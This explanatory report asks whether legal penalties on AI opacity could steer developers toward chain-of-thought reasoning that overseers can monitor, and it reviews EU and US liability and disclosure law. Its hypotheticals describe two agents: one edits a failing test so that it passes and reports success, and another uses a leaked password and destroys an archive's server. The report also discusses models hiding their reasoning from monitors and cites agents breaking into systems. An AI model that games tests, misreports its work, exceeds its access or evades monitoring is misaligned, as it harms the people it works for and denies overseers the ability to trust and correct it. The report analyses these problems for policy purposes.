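# Could legal penalties on opacity steer AI design toward monitorable reasoning?

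## What does it mean to penalise opacity in an AI system?

An AI system is opaque when its overseers or judges cannot work out its reasons for acting. An opacity penalty is any legal rule that leaves the system's developer or user worse off because of that opacity. The penalty may be a fine or a ban on sale, or it may come from the law of evidence. Under a rebuttable presumption, for instance, a court treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it, so a firm that cannot explain why its system did something may lose that point.

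Demands for explanation are older than today's AI, and many concern fairness, as when a bank's software refuses someone a loan. Safety is a newer motive. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser) broke into computer systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) responded that advances in capability must not come at the expense of scrutability. If the law made inscrutable systems more expensive to build, sell or defend in court, developers might build systems that people can monitor. This hope is based on the fact that current models do much of their harder reasoning in writing.

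### Why models write their reasoning down

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, which do arithmetic on long lists of numbers. It then adds the token to the text and runs the longer text through the layers again. Each run can do only a limited amount of work on a problem, but the model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, which becomes input for the next step. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down the working of a maths problem. The text a model writes for itself while working toward an answer or action is its chain of thought (CoT). Reasoning models are models trained to write long CoTs before they answer or act.

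Nearly all frontier systems are transformers, in which information moves only upward through a stack of layers during a run. A result computed near the top can return to the bottom only as a written token. For example, a model might be asked to square a number, keep the last few digits, and repeat this fifty times. Each squaring depends on the one before it, so they cannot be done in parallel, and if the stack has too few layers for all fifty, the model has to write down some of the intermediate results. Li and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without a chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC0, roughly those that a very shallow circuit of logic gates can solve. With T steps of chain of thought, and an internal width that grows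 only with the logarithm of the input's length, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure opacity. It treats a model's whole computation as a circuit of simple operations and marks the written tokens as readable. The model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest run of step-by-step computation it can do without passing through readable text. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper's upper bounds range from 4,490 operations in the smallest version measured to 11,662 in the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the largest model's bound. In general, a transformer with L layers, internal width D and T tokens has a depth on the order of L(log T + log D). Some other designs pass an internal state from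 token to token, and their depth is on the order of (L + T) log D, which grows linearly with the length of the text.

Researchers use the term "latent reasoning" for reasoning that a model does in its internal numerical states without writing anything down. The extreme form is nicknamed "neuralese". A milder, related design is recurrent depth, or the looped transformer, which passes internal states through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token.

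The architecture forces a model to write something down on a long enough problem, but it does not guarantee that people can read it, since the tokens could in principle serve as a private code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues attribute the readability to training history, because a model first learns to predict human writing and then carries the ordinary meanings of words into its chain of thought. They add that much heavier training on problem-solving could weaken this effect.

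### What a monitor does with the text

Suppose a firm asks a coding agent to get its payments software to pass all the tests by evening. One test, which checks how refunds are rounded, keeps failing. The agent writes in its chain of thought: "The rounding bug runs through four modules. It's quicker to change the expected value in the test." It then edits the test file and reports that all the tests pass.

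A monitor is usually a second language model that reviews the agent's actions, its CoT, or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes this practice at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere. Here the monitor would flag the second sentence, and the firm's software could block the edit or call in a person. Cheating would be harder to detect from the actions alone, because programmers edit test files every day for good reasons, and the edit looks much the same whether the motive is maintenance or cheating.

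Four properties of such a system are easy to confuse, and a badly drafted rule could secure the wrong one. Legibility is how easily a human can follow a CoT, whether or not it is true to the model's computation. Had the agent written "exp val chg, pass, skip 4 mods", the note would have been just as true to the computation but less legible. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade legibility from 0 to 4, and five reasoning models from 2025 averaged over 97% of the maximum on hard problems they had solved. The paper separately graded coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer. A CoT in a language the user cannot read may score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage.

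Faithfulness is how far a CoT reflects the computation that produced the answer. If the agent had written "This test is out of date, so I will correct it" but had actually edited the test to get a quick pass, its CoT would be legible but unfaithful. Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because that would require reading the internal computation and comparing it with the text. Experimenters have to test it indirectly.

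Monitorability is how well an overseer can identify safety-relevant facts about a model's behaviour from what they can observe, which here is mainly its CoT. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) also counts actions, outputs and other available evidence. The agent's CoT could omit nearly all of its reasoning about refunds and still be monitorable on the point that matters if it mentions the plan to change the test. A long, mostly faithful CoT that left out that plan would be less useful to the overseer.

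An interpretable component is one whose internal workings a person can inspect and understand directly. Suppose the firm places a ten-line program between the agent and its files that refuses every change to the tests folder. An engineer can read those lines and know what the program will do in each case, without relying on the agent's own account. The agent's layers can't be read this way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, judged that methods for interpreting them did not yet offer insight comparable to CoT monitoring.

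### Technical, proprietary and evidential opacity

Suppose the altered test hides the bug, customers lose money, and one of them sues but cannot show why the software failed. The opacity is technical if the agent reasoned in internal states that nobody, including its developer, can decipher. It is proprietary if the firm has a clear CoT but refuses to hand it over as a trade secret, and evidential if the firm deleted the CoT after thirty days or never stored it. Her position in court is much the same in all three cases. *Liability regimes in the age of AI*, a 2022 analysis of the burden of proof, expected the opacity of complex systems to remain among the most critical obstacles for victims who must prove causation.

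This division differs slightly from a well-known earlier one in *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), which separated corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that arises from machine learning itself. In a legal setting, illiteracy matters less because a court or regulator can hire an expert, but missing records matter more because the expert needs logs to examine.

Technical opacity also comes in degrees, and it depends partly on how much time is available. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) defines the philosophers' version of opacity as a situation in which the person who must decide cannot survey the steps from input to output in time. By that standard, a million lines of plain English are opaque to an official who has only an afternoon to read them, unless another AI system reads them first.

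Legislators can address proprietary and evidential opacity directly by requiring a firm to disclose information, if only to a regulator under seal, and to keep records. Disclosure may not require the firm to reveal its designs. For example, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have outside evaluators verify opaque serial depth by interviewing employees, and would give staff a channel to report false statements.

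Technical opacity is different because a court order cannot produce an explanation that does not exist. The law can act only earlier, by influencing what developers build, or later, by deciding who bears the loss. Acting earlier is at least conceivable, because part of this opacity can be assessed from a system's design. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a form of the measure that an assessor can work out before training begins, from the architecture, the training recipe and the intended use.

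Only part of this opacity shows there, however. A model's no-CoT capability is how hard a task it can complete without writing any reasoning, and it rises with ordinary progress as well as with exotic designs. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that making the underlying model better at predicting text improves its no-CoT capability. AISI's tests suggest that this capability can rise quickly. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier. A penalty on technical opacity would therefore fall partly on a developer's choices and partly on a side effect of building better models.

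Astra also shows how the kinds of opacity compound, because proprietary opacity made it harder for outsiders to find out how technically opaque the model was. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth. OpenAI disputed the reporting. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), the company said that the model wrote out its reasoning less often than its predecessors, but that nobody had intended this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave one figure, a depth of computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but, as Hashim noted, he did not deny the use of recurrence.

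### The "fragile" opportunity

Fourteen months earlier, in July 2025, Pachocki had put his name to a warning on this subject. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which had about forty authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere, called the readable CoT a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. It gave two reasons why monitoring might work. Models need to write down their reasoning on hard tasks, and they tend to do so on easier ones. The first reason is stronger, because a change in training can weaken the tendency. Still, some dangerous acts take little reasoning, and a harmless-looking CoT is weak evidence of safety when the model could have managed without one.

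The paper calls the opportunity fragile because several ordinary engineering decisions could end it. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, typically rewards right answers however the model reached them, so with enough of it the text may drift away from legible English. Developers may also grade the CoT itself, for brevity or politeness, which teaches the model to write what graders like. Even grading only the final answer can put milder pressure on the CoT, because the same network writes both. New architectures may move the reasoning out of text and into latent states. The paper also raises the possibility that a model aware of the monitor could learn to hide its reasoning.

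The 2025 paper recommended that developers voluntarily build tests of monitorability, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding what to train and release. The Frontier Model Forum endorsed similar norms in January 2026, though it preferred architectures that need a chain of thought (CoT) only "all else equal". The system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Astra, which came out that September, reported lower CoT monitorability than earlier models had; the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces the passage. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the model's sharpest critics, had co-authored the 2025 paper, as TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) pointed out. By December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, some faster than they had expected. This decline under voluntary norms is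 the best argument for trying firmer rules, although it does not show how much of the decline any rule could have prevented.

Korbak and colleagues also gave lawmakers a reason for caution. They declined to recommend that developers show CoTs to users, because exposure could create pressure to train the text to "look safe" and so avoid legal and reputational trouble. If the coding agent's sentence about the test becomes the claimant's best exhibit, the developer's easiest way to avoid this is to build an agent that edits the test and writes nothing about it. An opacity penalty therefore has to cost the developer more than the liability the sentence would create. Korbak and colleagues also doubted that protecting the CoT should always take priority, since some training that shapes the reasoning directly might make models safer.

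### Four conditions for a penalty to work

A penalty steers design toward monitorable reasoning only if all of the following hold:

1. The rule raises the cost of opacity.
2. That cost exceeds what the developer gains from opacity.
3. The developer responds by changing the design.
4. The changed design is truly easier to monitor.

A penalty on opacity can fail at several separate points. It does not raise a developer's costs if regulators cannot detect a breach, or if a customer who had no say in the design pays instead. The gain from opacity may also be large. Giving it up means accepting the monitorability tax, the extra cost or lost performance of keeping a model monitorable, and a firm in a close race will accept this tax only to avoid something worse. A developer facing a heavy penalty may still leave the design alone and buy insurance, avoid the jurisdiction, or produce an explanation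 for show, which satisfies the rule or the reader but does not reflect how the system works. Even an honest redesign may yield more text without making misconduct easier to spot.

All the conditions must hold for the penalty to work. If each had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, they would all hold about one time in four. If the penalty is too small, the developer pays it and the system stays as opaque as before. A redesign that produces only reassuring text could be worse, because overseers may relax their other checks in response and end up worse off than with no rule.

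## What does the law do now when nobody can explain an AI system?

Opacity usually hurts the person who sues. Under tort law, which governs compensation for harm, claimants must prove their case, and they have less evidence when nobody can explain the system. Newer statutes in the EU and the United States reduce this disadvantage in some cases. Several also impose fines on developers that withhold information, but none fines a developer simply for building a model whose reasoning nobody can read.

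### What an injured person must prove

The coding agent that edited a refund test would make a poor tort case, because US courts generally reject negligence and product liability claims for purely financial loss. Suppose instead that the agent was working on software for an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a hospital patient's vein. The agent changes a failing test, a dosing bug remains, and an overdose injures a patient. She could sue the pump's maker, the AI model's developer, or both.

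To win a negligence claim, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and injured her as a result. Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, and many US states require a claimant who challenges a design to show that a feasible alternative would have reduced the risk. In both kinds of claim, she must show that her account is more likely true than not. US courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the companion chatbot service Character.AI to proceed, and the advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model state law that would treat frontier AI models as products.

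Opacity makes each step of her claim harder to prove. If nobody can work out why the agent edited the test, she will struggle to identify a design that would have prevented it, or to show that the developer should have foreseen it. If a doctor might have ordered the same dose, she may not even be able to show that the software caused it. She needs an expert on each of these points, and the experts may cost more than the claim is worth.

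Courts let some claimants prove a defect without explaining it. Under the US malfunction doctrine, a jury may infer a defect from an accident if such accidents do not ordinarily happen without one. In 2013 a federal judge in California allowed a trial on a claim that a Toyota had accelerated by itself, although the claimant's experts could not identify the exact software fault. A patient who received ten times the ordered dose could rely on similar reasoning. Opacity most hurts claims where the harm seems like it could have happened without a defect.

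A claimant could also complain about the opacity itself, arguing that a careful developer would have used a model with a readable chain of thought and monitored it. Common practice in the industry would not be a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though tug owners did not generally supply them. But that claim was easier to prove, because the court knew what the weather broadcasts had contained. A claimant against an AI developer would have to prove what a differently built model would have written, and that a monitor would have caught the problem.

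### When the reasoning becomes evidence

Before trial in a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, including stored CoTs. This process is called discovery. In the copyright litigation between *The New York Times* and OpenAI, a federal court in 2025 ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. The patient's lawyer would want to read the jury any sentence where the pump agent explained why it changed the test.

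That sentence is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model wrote it and a firm is normally answerable for what its people knew or should have found out. Monitoring records create a greater legal risk for the developer. Suppose its monitor flagged 400 similar edits in March, staff closed the alerts without acting, and the overdose happened in June. The alerts are evidence that the firm had notice, which supports a finding of negligence and perhaps punitive damages. Courts add punitive damages to punish conscious disregard for other people's safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and evidence that managers knew of the crash-test results was central to the case. A developer whose model wrote nothing readable would have had fewer alerts and could more plausibly claim ignorance.

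US procedure does little to counter this. Courts can penalise a party that loses electronic records after it should have expected a lawsuit, and if the judge finds that the party meant to deprive the other side of them, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party. Before a lawsuit is foreseeable, however, a firm may generally delete records on a routine schedule, and no general rule requires it to create them. A developer can therefore lawfully reduce its legal exposure by keeping chains of thought for only a few days, monitoring less, or building a model that writes out less of its reasoning.

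Firms respond to incentives of this kind. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed people who deal with data breaches and found that lawyers often restricted what forensic investigators put in writing, for fear that claimants would obtain it. The companies then had less to learn from when they repaired their defences. This is a close parallel with CoT, but leaving a report unwritten takes almost no effort, whereas changing how a frontier model reasons is a major engineering decision.

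In an invented example, a developer faces 40 claims a year worth $5 million each, and readable traces raise the claimants' success rate from 30% to 45%. The traces then add $30 million a year to the developer's expected liability. If it has $10 billion in annual sales and switching to a less readable model would lose even 1% of them, it would give up $100 million in sales to save $30 million. But if it fears a single $2 billion lawsuit, the same 15-point increase adds $300 million in expected liability, which is more than the lost sales.

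Traces also help defendants. A CoT might show that the hospital had told the agent to skip the test, and a developer with no record has little evidence to rebut the inference a jury draws from a tenfold overdose. On balance, the incentive looks strong enough to shorten retention periods and discourage developers from looking into alerts, but it is probably too weak to determine which architecture they choose. It would still add weight to a choice a developer already favoured for other reasons.

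### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has gone furthest in shifting the burden of proof. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless. They still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive eases that burden in stages.

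She first gives the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with trade secrets protected. It can also require the defendant to present that evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way. For the pump, this might mean a readable account of the agent's logs instead of a million raw lines. According to the directive's preamble, a defendant may have to compile new documents from the evidence it holds.

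The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, or if the claimant shows either that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if that kind of injury is typically consistent with such a defect. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

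A further provision deals with technical opacity. If, even after disclosure, a claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or a causal link, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, she need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. The preamble's examples of complexity include machine learning and causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. To show that the difficulty exists, she does not have to explain the system's characteristics or how they make proof harder.

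How much this helps depends on the country. In Germany, a civil court must ordinarily be convinced that a fact is true, so a presumption based on likelihood makes a defect considerably easier to prove. In Ireland, the ordinary civil standard is already the balance of probabilities, so a claimant who can show that a defect is likely may have proved it without the presumption.

The effect on developers is also uneven. A developer that has a clear CoT and refuses to disclose it faces a presumption of defect, so the law does penalize proprietary opacity. But the disclosure duty covers only evidence at a developer's disposal, so a developer that never had a readable CoT has withheld nothing. It faces the weaker complexity provision instead, and only after the claimant has shown likelihood some other way. This developer is worse off than under the old law if the claimant has good circumstantial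 evidence, but if that evidence is thin, it may still be better off than a developer whose CoT shows the mistake.

A defence in the directive may even favour opacity. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, so a firm cannot rely on its own ignorance. But if no existing method could have revealed what a model with latent reasoning was doing, its developer has an argument that is unavailable to the developer of a model with readable reasoning. Member states may restrict this defence under certain conditions.

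The directive also excludes many losses. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. The customers who received wrong refunds could not use it, because it does not cover purely financial loss.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and the rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. A model already on sale stays under the 1985 regime unless a substantial modification makes it count as a new product. Lawyers long disputed whether software was a product under that regime. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The court must interpret existing national law in line with the directive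 as far as possible, but it cannot apply a presumption that national law excludes.

### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

The European Commission had planned a second law for claims based on fault, including many that the product rules do not cover. Its proposed AI Liability Directive (2022) would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume that a defendant who refused had breached the duty of care. Courts would also have presumed that a defendant's breach caused the AI's output if the claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output had harmed her.

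Under the proposal's exception for high-risk systems, the presumption would not have applied if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. This exception matters for design because a developer with usable records would have gone to court in a better position than one without them. The incentive is the opposite in US discovery, where a good record mostly gives the other side evidence to use.

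The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so that October. It said it did not expect the Parliament and the member states to agree. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the revised product rules made a further law unnecessary, and the Commission was by then promising to simplify regulation. Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that dropping it would leave legal uncertainty that favoured large technology companies. Fault-based claims remain under each member state's own laws, most of which leave the claimant to prove the link.

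### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act applies before any injury occurs. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must test them, assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents. They must also keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, including a description of the model's architecture and the reasons for key design choices. The Commission can also demand access to the model, including its source code. So European officials could ask OpenAI whether Astra uses recurrent depth, although they would have to protect the answer as a trade secret.

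The code of practice that accompanies the Act mentions CoT, though the Act itself does not. Published in July 2025, the code gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to give independent evaluators access to the CoTs of their most capable models, if available. The code also lists transparency into CoT reasoning among emerging safety measures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The "if available" condition limits how far the access provision can influence design, because a developer whose model writes no CoT can meet the commitment without sharing anything.

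Providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, must build in automatic logging and keep the logs for at least six months. These logs record events while the system runs but need not contain any reasoning. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed deferring them to no later than December 2027 for systems in listed uses and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

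The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine that large could influence design, but the duty is to assess and reduce risk, so the Commission would have to argue that an unmonitorable design breached that duty.

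Experience with incident reporting suggests that even the clearer duties are open to dispute. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a May 2026 incident that OpenAI did not report, involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The company has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute suggests that uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason, since its scope depends heavily on how one reads a single definition.

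### California, New York and Illinois

American states have mostly chosen disclosure over liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that several states' bills shifted toward transparency after the controversy over SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus that developers should publish and apply safety frameworks, which describe how they find and reduce severe risks.

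California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a risk framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and disclose with each new model the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while equipping public bodies to check their claims. The statute comes closest to monitorability in requiring the framework to address the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. It does not mention chains of thought or give outside evaluators a right to see them.

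Brookings argues that the law's standard for catastrophic risk creates a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. That reading is generous when applied to opacity, because the developer writes the framework on which much of the duty depends. If the developer promises in its framework to monitor chains of thought, stopping could be a violation. But it may amend the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, and a developer that never promised monitoring doesn't have to justify going without it.

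A subtler problem with the incident rules is that a developer may have more to report if it can read its model's reasoning. A critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The best evidence of deception is often the model's own chain of thought. A developer that cannot read it may see only an odd action and report nothing.

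New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an amendment signed in March 2026 closely aligned it with California's law. The New York law applies from January 2027. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whereas California's is $1 million per violation.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires AI developers to hire an independent third party to audit their safety practices. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that no other US jurisdiction has imposed this requirement, and describes the three laws as apparently coordinated. An auditor is better placed than the public to notice that a company has stopped monitoring its agents, but can read only the records that the company's systems produced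 and kept.

Penalties differ so much between jurisdictions that they would affect design decisions differently. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum penalty is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. The state laws may influence developers more through repeated penalties and publicity than through the size of a single fine. KPMG (2026) suggests that they could become a de facto national standard, but warns that the federal government may challenge or override some state AI laws.

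### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026, but members had proposed several. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the news outlet Transformer (2026), compares the three most developed: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would place a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

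Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. The approval requirement could become a strong penalty on opacity if the regulator chose to refuse any firm that could not show what its model was doing, because the firm would lose sales for as long as the refusal lasted.

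The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, two Democrats and a Republican in the House, promise safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The announcement mentions neither CoT nor monitorability. According to Transformer, the draft would also put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability would help the pump patient, who would no longer need the agent's reasons to show that its developer had been careless. It would apply equally to readable and unreadable models, so it would favour readable ones only to the extent that monitoring prevents accidents.

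Other drafts would combine federal rules with limits on state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a bill under negotiation in the Senate would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text when the article appeared in September. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on model development for three years. Such an override could remove the duties in California, New York and Illinois before anyone had learned whether they changed how developers design AI systems.

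The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed text. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill has sponsors from both parties and that the House referred it to committee on 23 July. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopts much of the state model: published frameworks, yearly compliance audits, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Auditors would get timely access to all records, personnel and systems reasonably necessary for their work. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether their risk controls were adequate. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a sponsor, describes the regulator's rulemaking power as narrow.

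The bill does not mention CoT or monitorability in its definitions, its requirements for frameworks, or its reporting and audit duties. Its right of access is still broad enough to cover stored CoTs. However, its retention duties cover audit reports and redacted information, and do not require developers to keep what their models write. Breaches of the transparency and reporting rules carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately, so a developer that refused an auditor access for a year could owe $365 million. That is a serious penalty for proprietary opacity, but a developer could avoid it by giving the auditor every file it has on a model, even if nobody understands the model.

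The July text has provisions in case technology changes faster than the methods used to check it. Verification organisations would have to explain how their methods will keep pace with changes in frontier models, and each assessment would have to describe any limits on their ability to judge the developer's framework. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if technological change made its methods obsolete. If a developer moved its model's reasoning out of text, an organisation that had relied on reading that text could lose its licence, but the developer would face no automatic penalty.

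## Which stronger penalties have been proposed, and how would each work?

Legal scholars have proposed rules that would make a developer pay more solely because nobody can follow its model's reasoning. Courts or legislatures could adapt other rules to do the same.

The case for such rules is largely about accountability. O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine it. They start from the incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

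Who should answer for such an act depends partly on why the agent did it. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) explains that courts usually work out what people intended from emails, memos and cross-examination, and that an opaque AI system provides no equivalent. A court can infer little about the people who built or deployed the system, because they may not have foreseen what it would do.

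Written reasoning has partly filled this gap. It was essential to the outside investigations of the Hugging Face break-in, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Courts might also try to judge an agent by asking whether a person who did the same thing would have broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* predicts that this comparison will become strained as agents grow less like people, for example by reasoning in latent space.

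Lawmakers and judges have at least seven tools that could serve O'Keefe and Winter's aim of keeping capable AI scrutable, though several were designed for other problems.

### A ruined server

A hypothetical accident shows how the penalties differ. A surveying firm asks an AI agent to download 10,000 old maps from a small archive's website, which limits each visitor to 50 downloads an hour, so the job would take more than eight days. The agent finds a maintenance page that the archive's technicians mistakenly left public. It contains a password and instructions for lifting the limit by installing new firmware, the software built into a machine's hardware. The agent logs in and installs it, but the installation fails halfway and ruins the server's disks, including the backup. The disks held 400,000 scanned maps, which will cost $2 million to rescan at $5 each.

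Network logs record every step, so the only dispute is over why the agent used the password. If it took the page for advice to visitors, the archive's own mistake was largely to blame. If it understood that the page was for staff and used the password anyway, it broke in. The logs look the same in both cases, and an unreadable agent leaves nothing else. A readable agent might also have left a sentence that settles the matter, such as "This page is for technicians, but the password works and I could finish tonight."

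### Presuming a malfunction

Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, propose a rebuttable presumption that US judges could adopt themselves. It would apply when someone uses an opaque, advanced AI system to make consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor would then have to explain the decision, because that party is best placed to provide the information. The article applies the presumption to a current employment case about disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral hiring practice screens out a protected group at a higher rate.

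The agent made no decision about an individual when it ruined the archive's disks, so a court would have to stretch the proposal to cover the damage. If it did, and the agent were unreadable, the court would presume a malfunction, and the developer would have to show that the agent misread the page innocently. The developer would have almost no evidence of this, so it would probably pay the $2 million. If the agent were readable, the presumption wouldn't arise, but the archive would still win because the sentence about the password proves its case.

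This rule penalizes opacity by making developers of unreadable agents lose cases they deserved to win. Suppose the readable agent had been innocent and had written, "This page tells visitors how to speed up downloads." Its developer could produce that sentence as evidence and would probably win. The developer of an equally innocent but unreadable agent would still have to pay.

The size of that penalty depends on what the developer must do to rebut the presumption. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a federal civil case ordinarily requires the other side only to produce some evidence, and the claimant must still persuade the jury. Similarly, under *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), an employer accused of intentional discrimination only has to offer evidence of a legitimate reason, and the worker must then prove that it was a pretext.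 A developer could rebut a presumption this weak by hiring an expert with a plausible story about the agent. Such a story would be less likely to succeed if the developer had to persuade the jury. State law generally decides how strong a presumption is for claims under state law, such as the archive's.

### Drawing conclusions from missing records

A court can also hold missing evidence against the party that should have kept it. US courts now do this mainly when someone destroys records after a lawsuit has become foreseeable. A stronger rule would require every developer to create and keep a set list of records, such as an agent's actions, its CoT and its monitor's alerts. If the archive showed that a required record was missing and that the gap damaged its case, the jury could infer that the record would have helped the archive, or the judge could require the developer to disprove the archive's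 claim.

Florida has a rule like this for surgery. In *Public Health Trust v. Valcin* (1987), a hospital could not produce the notes from an operation. The state's supreme court held that if the lack of such notes prevents a patient from making her case, the hospital must prove that the surgery was not negligent.

In *Tort Liability under Uncertainty* (2001), Ariel Porat and Alex Stein argue that someone who wrongfully deprives an injured person of the evidence she needs does her a separate harm, which they call evidential damage. A court could respond by shifting the burden of proof or by making the wrongdoer pay for the evidential damage. It could value that damage as a lost chance of winning. If the archive would have had an 80% chance of winning $2 million with a full record, and has a 30% chance without one, the missing record cost it $1 million.

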